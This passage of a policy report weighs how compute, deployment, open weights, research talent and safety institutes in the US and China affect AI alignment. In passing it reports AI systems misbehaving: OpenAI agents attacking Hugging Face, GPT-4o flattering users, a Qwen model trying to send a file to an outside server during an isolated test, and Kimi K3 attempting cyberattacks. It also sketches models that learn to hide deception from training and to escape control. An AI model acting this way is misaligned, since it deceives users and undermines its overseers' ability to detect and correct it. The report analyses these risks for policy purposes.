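In each of the last three rows, customers lose about two months' worth of service. Using the compute early works best because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that comes later, and because the laboratory's chips and models are least valuable to customers then. The last row assumes that customers couldn't use the chips freed when capability research ends. If they could, a delay would deprive them of more service than taking the compute from them now.

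The answer also changes when capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, because taking a little from such a large share hardly slows the research. According to Anthropic's accounts, paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. From these figures, Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the remaining 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

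None of this shows that a country with more chips gets more safety. In the model's baseline, the rate of safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety research receives, not the total. Under Gan's formulas, a laboratory with twice as many chips and the same split would finish its takeoff in a little over 14 months instead of 18, but its safety researchers would learn no faster per month. That may be too pessimistic, and Gan also tries versions in which more chips speed up safety work. In the baseline, even doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by only a fifth, because half the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

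Very little is public about the share of compute that actually goes to safety. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, using best-effort labels. If all the compute that didn't serve paying customers counted as research, safety's share would be around 4% of the company's total. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Its capacity roughly tripled each year to 2025, so the full pledge would have been only about 2% of its 2025 capacity.

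No Chinese developer appears to have published a comparable figure. Epoch AI has broken down spending by MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, but it doesn't list safety separately. The accord that six American AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't set a share for safety either. Comparing national compute is therefore almost useless for judging which country uses more of it for safety research.

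### When cheaper compute makes AI more dangerous

Governments change the price of compute whenever they subsidize data centres or restrict chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what that does to safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (an amount *P*) and safety (an amount *S*). Two formulas turn the compute into results:

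- performance = *B* × *P*^β
- safety = *A* × *S*^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its capability grows. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety level is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so a level of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The winner gets a prize, but a disaster cancels the prize and hurts everyone. All developers pay for their compute.

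With identical developers, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Take two developers, each with safety odds of 4 to 1, and let α and β both be 0.5, so that quadrupling the compute doubles the result. The turning point is then θ = 1. Now let compute become cheap enough for both to double what they spend it on, without changing the split:

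| θ | New odds for each developer | Chance that each avoids disaster | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% | 68% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 55% |

In the bottom row, the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. If a developer there doubled its performance compute, it would have to quadruple its safety compute to keep the danger the same. In the full model, developers also change how they split compute between performance and safety when the price changes, and Jensen and colleagues solve for the new split by computer. They checked their claims at many parameter values but didn't prove them.

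Nobody knows θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which harmless and helpful language models scaled similarly, which is evidence in favour of cheap compute. But the experiment used models far weaker than today's, and giving harmless answers is quite different from being correctable. If highly capable systems are better at hiding their behaviour, θ is probably high in the range that matters most for loss of control, and a general fall in compute prices would make things worse.

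A subsidy for one developer works differently. If it is large enough, rivals can't compete, and the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. A small subsidy can do harm, because it intensifies the race without ending it. (The result for large subsidies also fails if developers want powerful AI for its own sake, which some plainly do.)

When safety gets moderately harder as performance rises, a limited subsidy should go to the more productive developer, since a wider gap relieves some of the pressure on it. When the difficulty rises more steeply, it is better to subsidize nobody. When safety is easy to combine with performance, helping the weaker developer can be better, because otherwise it skimps on safety to keep up.

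In the model, subsidizing the developer that cares most about safety works if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If their attitudes differ only modestly, or if every developer's system is a danger, the subsidy can backfire by pushing the less careful rival to take more risks. This weakens the argument that American developers should have cheaper compute because they are more careful.

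Export controls raise the price of computing power for the rival instead of lowering it for the leader, so these results don't apply exactly. The results do suggest that controls are most dangerous when they cause the rival to fall behind but not to stop competing.

### Restraining AI through its hardware

Compute could also give governments leverage over AI development. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could restrain AI by banning training runs above a set amount of compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but a frontier training run may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centres that inspectors could find and monitor. New chips are even easier to track, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, using lithography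 machines and memory from a few suppliers.

The limit has to apply to training because a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and a government has no known way to prove to another that every copy is gone.

This power could fade in three ways. Chips may spread to so many owners and countries that enough for a large training run go uncounted. Developers may learn to train one model across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Better methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed. At the rates Barnett cites, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need 1,000 between 13 months and a little over four years from now. Barnett considers the spread of hardware difficult to reverse and progress in methods almost impossible to reverse.

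A limit on chips wouldn't stop the research behind that progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. No known method could find every cluster that small. Researchers still need big clusters to confirm their ideas, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. But it is not publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research.

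For the next few years, the United States could use its control over computing power most effectively on its own AI developers. The most capable developers are American, and many of them rent chips from five American cloud companies that already know how many each customer uses. Restricting China's access to chips does nothing to restrain these developers. A US government that wanted to slow them could start with the cloud companies, but it would also need some assurance that China was slowing down, which raises the problem of verification.

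### Whether export controls preserve the lever

Barnett favours controls on chip-making equipment because they keep production in a few places. The case for controlling the chips themselves is more mixed.

Export controls have already shifted demand. After official Nvidia exports to China paused, Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. If China made its own chips, an American embargo could not cut off its supply, and its factories would be harder for outsiders to monitor. Smuggling also makes monitoring harder, because chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold openly go to owners who have reason to hide them.

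Selling chips to China freely wouldn't necessarily preserve this leverage, though. China wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and chips already delivered keep working after shipments stop. Huawei makes so few chips that a separate Chinese supply chain is still a weak substitute, and Epoch expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The equipment controls probably preserve governments' ability to restrain AI for some years. The chip controls keep China's stock of chips smaller for now but leave outsiders knowing less about it, and that tradeoff gets worse as Chinese production grows.

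Renting out chips could avoid some of this trade-off, because the hardware stays in data centres where its owner can count it and cut off access. Barnett therefore recommends cloud access over direct sales to small buyers. American rules currently make little use of this advantage. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters of the H200 must show that their sales won't reduce supply to American customers. This requirement protects those customers' access to chips but doesn't provide oversight of the exported ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, because without such rules the US government can't know how China is using the compute it gets.

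## Deployment and adoption

Developers use their chips both to train models and to run them for customers, so a country can lead in deployment without having the best model. It can lead in how many of its people use AI, how much AI its companies sell abroad, or how widely its open-weight models spread. The United States leads in foreign sales and China in open-weight models, while sources disagree about which country leads in domestic use.

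### Who uses whose AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates from the company's own usage data that 31.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, compared with 16.4% of Chinese people. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a news item on Microsoft's next report, puts the American figure at 33.0% in the second quarter. National counts are much higher. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that China's internet information centre counted over 700 million users by the end of June. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) covers a Pew survey that found 49% of American adults use chatbots.

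Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low. It implies about 160 million users, but one Chinese chatbot, Doubao, had 382 million monthly users by May, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile in TechNode (2026). Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's data cover parts of China poorly. China and the United States probably have similar rates of use, which would give China about four times as many users.

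*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) measures use abroad by tracking visits to American and Chinese chatbot sites across 135 countries, and finds that American models dominated. Chinese models lead in more recent data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that each country's models processed there. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

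| Kind of deployment | Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at home | Microsoft's estimate, ages 15–64, early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Use at home | National counts, mid-2026 | 49% of adults | Over 50% of the population |
| Sales and use abroad | Visits to chatbot sites worldwide, August 2025 | About 93% | At most 7% |
| Sales and use abroad | Tokens on OpenRouter, 5–11 October 2026 | 19 trillion | 87 trillion |
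| Open-weight models | Downloads over six months to August 2026 | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | Alibaba's Qwen over 3 billion |

Wang and Siler-Evans's website figures are over a year old, but the OpenRouter figures don't show that China has since overtaken the United States. Developers go to OpenRouter partly to compare prices, while many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. A token from a very cheap model also counts as much as one from an expensive model. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that American companies still earn far more direct revenue from their models. Downloads are a rough measure too, since one automated system can download the same model thousands of times.

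### Learning from users

The main safety argument for wide use is that users find faults that tests miss. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, a developer that tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If ten million people each have one conversation a day, about ten of them will run into it daily. Unhappy customers can then leave and injured ones can sue, which gives the developer a reason to be more careful.

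In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI later explained that its test results had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update first had liked it. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

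Users had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward agreement. The company thought this had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. User feedback is therefore better at correcting faults that annoy people than faults they enjoy. A larger user base doesn't solve this, because the extra ratings would have the same bias.

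Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, especially for children. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

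Some of the alleged behaviour is misalignment, since OpenAI presumably didn't want its chatbot to encourage delusions. The claim about how the company presented its product concerns OpenAI's honesty instead. The courts haven't ruled on either, but the threat of damages already gives developers a reason to test for this kind of harm. That threat is much weaker for a foreign company whose free model runs on somebody else's server.

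### Failures that users can't report

Users can only report failures in the models they have. A model that can't copy itself to another computer won't do so, however many people use it. The first model with that ability may be used inside the company for months before any customer sees it. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents at OpenAI, so customer complaints were unlikely to prevent it.

Concealed failures are even harder. Suppose a model deceives people in 200 conversations a day and does it clumsily in half of them. Users report the clumsy cases, the developer trains the model to stop, and the complaints end. The model still deceives people in 100 conversations a day, and the training may even have made it better at deception. The developer now has less reason to look for the problem.

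A developer that runs its own models can search its records for problems nobody has reported, and more users give it more to search. But Chan points out that someone with bad intentions could split a task between American and Chinese models to avoid detection. An AI agent with access to several models might do the same, and then no single company's records would contain the whole plan.

The value of wide use for alignment depends largely on whether milder failures come before dangerous ones. If weak models resist correction clumsily before strong ones do it well, wide use makes it more likely that somebody will notice early and find the cause. The attack on Hugging Face was a limited failure of this kind, and it helped persuade Amodei to support pacing. But if models learn to hide their behaviour before they can do much damage, a long record of satisfied customers is little evidence that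 the next model is safe.

### How wide use can make things worse

Revenue from customers helps pay for more capable models. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, while Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years. Wider adoption also increases the commercial prize that makes laboratories hurry in Gan's model. But it slows development slightly, because a chip running a model for customers can't train the next one at the same time.

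A country could also concentrate on using AI instead of advancing it. Chan says Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and are not aiming for AGI. JPMorgan Chase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly contrasts an American bet on the frontier with a Chinese bet on deployment at scale. If China is less interested in the frontier, that should leave more time for safety work.

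But the two strategies are hard to separate. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that widespread adoption of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption, and that this cycle helps Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building AGI, regardless of what officials want.

A system becomes harder for its developer to withdraw once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. Those users mostly missed a chatbot they liked. A hospital that had reorganized its work around a model would lose far more, so a developer that found a serious fault might keep the model running while it looked for a fix. Governments would face the same pressure on a larger scale, which is a reason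 to worry about very high adoption in the country that has to order a shutdown.

Wide use can also give AI systems the access they would need to escape control. Microsoft, which owns the code-sharing site GitHub, reports that projects there accepted 83,000 changes associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Copies of a model share its faults, so a misaligned coding agent could put the same hidden weakness into thousands of programs.

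The number of users is a poor measure of this danger, though. An AI gains less power from a hundred million people asking it for recipes than from one electricity company letting it run the grid. A country could have very high adoption and keep the risk fairly low if people checked what agents did and limited what the agents could access.

### What changes when the weights are public

When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can look inside the model, alter it, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, all without permission. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI company Cohere said Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. It isn't clear why the model did this, but Cohere could run it under its own conditions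 and publish what happened, which is a gain for the knowledge pathway.

A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update from everyone because the model ran on servers it controlled. If Alibaba fixed a fault in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, people with old copies would still have the fault until they chose to replace those copies. Developers have also built more than 300,000 models on top of the Qwen family, according to the Qwen team's count in Zhang's article. Some of these models may inherit faults that their users have no way to trace.

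Anyone with the weights can also train away a model's refusals or run it without the developer's filters. Most worries about this concern misuse, but the same methods could also undermine alignment by weakening whatever training makes a model accept correction. Somebody could then run the model on a long task without the developer monitoring it. Releasing the weights also gives rivals a finished AI system to build on, which goes further than the open publication of research that slows the race in Gan's model.

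For alignment, the value of open models to researchers probably outweighs these dangers as long as the models are too weak to evade control. They may not stay that weak much longer. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months, so today's may be roughly as capable as the best closed models released last summer, around the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that misjudges when open release becomes dangerous won't be able to correct the mistake.

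### Are Chinese developers moving away from open release?

Alibaba has started to restrict the use of its Qwen models. In early August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max and said it would publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). MiniMax, another Chinese developer, announced an open release at the same time. That week, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to charge large commercial users of the next open-weight Qwen a share of their revenue. In November Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed, which it hadn't done with earlier flagships.

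Other companies haven't clearly followed Alibaba. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after a delay, and Raschka's December comparison of open-weight models includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. So there isn't yet a national retreat from open weights, though Alibaba matters more than most companies because so many developers build on Qwen.

Money is a plausible motive. Free weights help a company win users from better-known rivals, but they also let other firms sell access to its model. Alibaba still wants wide use, and charges foreign customers $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, down from $2 for its open predecessor. It did emphasize safety at the launch. According to Stan, it removed training data that would have made the model better at cyberattacks and added training to reduce the risk from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. These changes address misuse, and Alibaba could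 have made them with open weights too.

If more Chinese developers close their best models, they will be able to withdraw a faulty one, as OpenAI did. But outsiders will find it harder to discover the fault and will depend more on companies that publish little about their safety testing.

### What a lead in deployment could change

Suppose 100 million people in other countries switch from a Chinese chatbot to an equally capable American one. The same number of people use AI as before, so faults have just as many chances to appear. The American company gains revenue, data and some influence over how those countries use AI. The odds of alignment improve only if that company learns more from its users, faces stricter courts, or puts more of the extra money into safety. The money could also raise the danger, since the company may well spend it on building its next model faster.

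Domestic adoption matters even less by itself. The United Arab Emirates tops Microsoft's ranking, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, but that gives it little influence over how foreign developers train the models its people use. It can decide how much access to give AI systems and whether to keep its hospitals and power stations able to run without them.

JPMorgan Chase expects China to gain data, geopolitical leverage and influence over standards if it becomes the main supplier of AI infrastructure to developing countries. China could gain all three even if its AI were badly aligned, as long as the faults went unnoticed. Influence over standards would help with alignment only if the standards required developers to look for such faults.

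## Research talent

Finding hidden faults in AI takes specialized skill. A country can employ more leading AI researchers than any other and still have very few who do this work, because almost everyone in the field works on something else.

### Where leading researchers train and work

Most comparisons count anyone with a paper at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, as a leading researcher. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* treats these authors as roughly the top 20% of the field. The 2019 and 2022 figures in the table below come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* For 2025, The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. The country of a researcher's first degree serves as a rough guide to origin.

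| Conference | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Works in China | Works in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | Nearly half | – | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | Half | 12% | 37% | 32% |

Britain employs about 4% of the 2025 authors, slightly fewer than South Korea. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten universities that taught the most authors as undergraduates are Chinese, and none is British. Counting papers instead of people gives a similar result. At a conference covered by The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), China, including Hong Kong, had more than half of the papers, and the United States had about 32%.

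A conference paper is a poor sign that someone could help align a frontier model. The papers in The Economist's sample had six or seven authors on average, and a student who ran one experiment counts as much as the head of the laboratory. Chinese academics often need such papers for promotion. Many of the best American researchers, by contrast, work at secretive companies, so some of the people who know most about frontier models may not be counted at all.

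Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a much broader definition, covering people with visible AI work such as research, data or models. It counts 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain. The data leave out China, so they can't show whether it or the United States is ahead.

### Migration and visas

Most Chinese researchers who were already working in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin authors who worked there in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. American research depends heavily on such people. About 35% of the 2025 authors at American institutions took their first degree in China, as many as took it in the United States.

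But fewer Chinese graduates now leave the country. The Economist found that 68% of the 2025 authors with a first degree from China had stayed there, up from about a third in 2019. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 28% had returned, up from 12%.

American policy probably explains part of the change. Since 2018, Chinese students have faced visa delays, talk of a complete ban and suspicion of spying. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. That September, the US government put a $100,000 fee on new petitions to bring workers from abroad on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers.

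China has been trying to attract the same people. In October 2025 it opened a K visa for young science and technology graduates, who don't need an employer to sponsor them. Its Qiming Plan offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), grants and help with housing.

Net arrivals of researchers in the United States, which Stanford HAI gives as a 12-month average, fell from 325 at the 2022 peak to 26 in 2025. The visa fee can't have caused much of that drop, since it applied only from late September. Britain's net figure was about 5, the second highest of the 21 countries in the data. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), which covers people with PhDs in every field, reports that moves between countries fell by 19% in a year and that English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe. These flows are tiny compared with the 220,520 people already in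 the United States, so they will take years to change where most researchers work.

### How few work on safety

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on governance and other non-technical questions. These are rough estimates based on the staff of known organizations, so they probably miss people whose employers don't call their work safety, especially in China. Some of the 600 probably study misuse, so the number working on alignment may be smaller.

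The 21 countries in Stanford HAI's count have a total of about 523,000 AI authors and inventors. If all 600 technical safety researchers were in that group, they would make up about 0.1% of it, or one person in 900. The true share is uncertain because the two counts use different definitions, but even ten times that share would be only about 1%. No count seems to treat countries or employers consistently enough to rank them by number of alignment researchers.

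### Does attracting talent improve alignment?

Suppose Aldria attracts 900 AI researchers from Besmark, with the usual mix of specialties. Aldria gains one technical safety researcher and 899 people who do other work, many of whom make AI more capable. The world has as many researchers as before, so the odds of alignment change only if the 900 do different work in Aldria than they did in Besmark. If Aldria's frontier developers hire them to build stronger models, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and everyone has less time for safety work.

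Changing what researchers work on could achieve far more than migration could. If 60 people moved into technical safety from elsewhere in AI, the world's technical safety workforce would grow by a tenth, with little effect on the rest of the field. The newcomers would need experienced colleagues to train them, and some would be bad at the work, but no plausible change in migration would produce 60 safety researchers as easily.

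IFP, an American think tank, proposes a conditional version of this, in which the government would encourage companies to move staff and chips away from the riskiest work if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Those staff and chips could go to making models safer, strengthening society's defences or spreading the AI that already exists. Only the first adds to alignment research, so a company could follow the plan without hiring anyone for it.

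The case for attracting talent is stronger when the people already work on alignment. Someone who can study an unreleased model inside the company that built it will probably learn more than someone who has to wait until it is released. But when a researcher moves from Besmark to Aldria, Besmark loses that person's help, and its developers may need it more than Aldria's do.

The number of researchers may also matter less as AI takes over more of their work. In a test that IFP describes, Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. If that holds for other problems, the supply of chips will limit safety research more than the supply of researchers, though people will still have to decide whether to trust the results.

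### What researchers take with them

Yang Zhilin earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University and a PhD at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models have since come within months of the best American models. Yang is one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. Two of the ten founded companies, two lead teams at large technology firms and five are professors at top universities.

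Returnees like these could spread safety methods and norms as well as technical skill. A researcher who has watched a company delay a model for testing knows that such delays are possible. Moonshot has shown little sign of this influence so far, since Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American assessment. Yang also left American academia before most of today's safety practices existed, so his case is weak evidence about researchers who leave frontier developers now.

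A growing share of Chinese researchers who train abroad return home, and they could bring safety norms back with them. But many of China's best researchers never left. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, which startled American companies in January 2025, had a foreign degree. DeepSeek also has the lowest safety score of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index, though one company is not enough to establish a pattern. Visa rules that keep Chinese researchers out of American labs may protect some secrets, but they also keep those researchers away from American safety teams.

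### Employees as a check on developers

Frontier developers compete for a small number of people, which gives those people some power over their employers. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer complained in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that many of them offered few details.

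In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort by governments to develop the technical and political tools to deliberately slow automated AI research. They argued that companies were close to fully automating this research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down was a good response.

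IFP found empirical support for the first claim but thought the other two rested more on qualitative arguments. It noted that the letter gave no specific justification for any of them. The letter has more than twice as many signatures as there were people working on technical safety worldwide in 2025, so many of the signatories almost certainly had other jobs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Amodei have both suggested that they would support managing the pace of development, but it is hard to tell how much the letter influenced them.

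The letter asked governments to act and didn't require any company to change its plans that week. Employees who object to a particular decision have a harder time. According to a letter from 20 House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, notes that the House letter's source for this exchange is The New York Times. If the account is right, the employees reported the problem to the right people but couldn't make them act.

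### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said its investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

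The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

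Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. It found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Since the messages disappeared, either side may struggle to prove its case.

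Both accounts could be partly true, because enforcing a genuine secrecy rule can also cut off one of the ways outsiders learn about a company's safety problems. The researchers fear that the dismissals have already made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly. The House Democrats asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

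### Whistleblower protection

American law would protect only some of this behaviour. IFP wants Congress to pass a law protecting AI whistleblowers, and until it does, much depends on the states. California's SB 53 covers employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to a manager with authority over them, the state attorney general or a federal authority, but that list doesn't include researchers at other organizations, even if the employee contacts them privately.

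The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and the EU's AI Act extends it to reports of violations of the Act. A company that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. People can also go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, and a developer may lose control of a model without first breaking any rule.

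China has scattered whistleblower provisions instead of a general law. Its Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report a threat to network security and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential. That helps an employee willing to go to the state, but not one who would rather talk to a journalist or a foreign evaluator.

Immigration rules can undermine these protections. Nearly half of the people who earn AI-related PhDs in the United States are not citizens, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). A worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A researcher in that position has a strong reason to keep quiet, even when the law forbids retaliation. The US government could make employees a stronger check on developers by giving foreign researchers more time to change jobs, even if this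 attracted no additional researchers.

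## Capacity for safety research

A country's capacity for safety research consists of people, money, compute, access to frontier models, and enough influence to make others act on the findings. Besides the freedom to speak, employees who worry about a model need chips to test it, permission to examine its internals, and managers or officials who will act on what they find.

Researchers, compute, access to models and the standing to influence release decisions are poor substitutes for each other. An institute with 200 researchers but no access to unreleased models can study only what developers already sell. A company team with complete access achieves little if executives release the model regardless of its findings. People and compute are both scarce. Only about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2025, and safety appears to get a few percent of a frontier developer's compute.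 Access and standing depend on institutions, which differ a good deal between Britain, the United States and China.

### Who tests the models

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023 as a research organization inside its technology ministry. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and it tests some models before release, when the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. UK AISI also gives away some of its tools, including a testing toolkit called Inspect and, since June 2026, parts of the software behind its evaluations. It has agreed to work with Germany and with Australia's safety institute.

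Much of the recent work published by CAISI, the American counterpart, assesses Chinese models, whose weights it can download and run without needing permission. These assessments cover capability and misuse, and contribute less to alignment methods.

In China several bodies share this work. The table compares three of them with the British and American institutes.

| Body | Kind of organization | Examples of published work |
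|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Research organization in a ministry | Tests of unreleased models; open testing software; studies of oversight |
| CAISI | Part of a standards agency | Assessments of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2; a joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI |
| Beijing-AISI | Research institute | A study of how ready 24 countries are for frontier AI risks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Nonprofit laboratory | A risk framework; tests for deception and self-replication |
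| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | Co-author of the Shanghai framework |

No public source seems to compare the budgets and staff of all five on the same terms. None of the three Chinese bodies appears to have published tests of another developer's unreleased model, which is the clearest difference between them and UK AISI.

None of the five is a regulator. China's internet regulator does require providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. So the Chinese state has power over releases but doesn't clearly use it to look for loss of control. Britain's institute looks for such dangers but can't order a developer to delay a release.

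Founding an institute may be easier than building technical capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the 24-country study in the table, concludes that most of the countries have fairly well-prepared institutions but are weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study relies on public information, so it could miss work that governments keep secret.

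### Counting safety research by country

There seems to be no recent count of alignment papers by country. Counts of all AI papers are a poor substitute, because China produces a great many, but few of its top laboratories had published safety evaluation results by 2025. Any count of papers would also miss what companies learn about their own models but don't publish.

Many of the papers would be hard to assign to a single country. The six people who wrote the paper on Chinese safety policies work at institutions in China, Britain and the United States. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the 24-country study. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues has a writer from Concordia AI, two senior advisers from Tsinghua University and a secretariat staffed partly by UK AISI.

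American and Chinese developers take part in the same safety reports much less than researchers from the two countries do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the report by Bengio and colleagues, but no Chinese developer did. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the 24-country study, but no American frontier developer did. This matters because developers have to apply the findings.

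### Does it matter where a method comes from?

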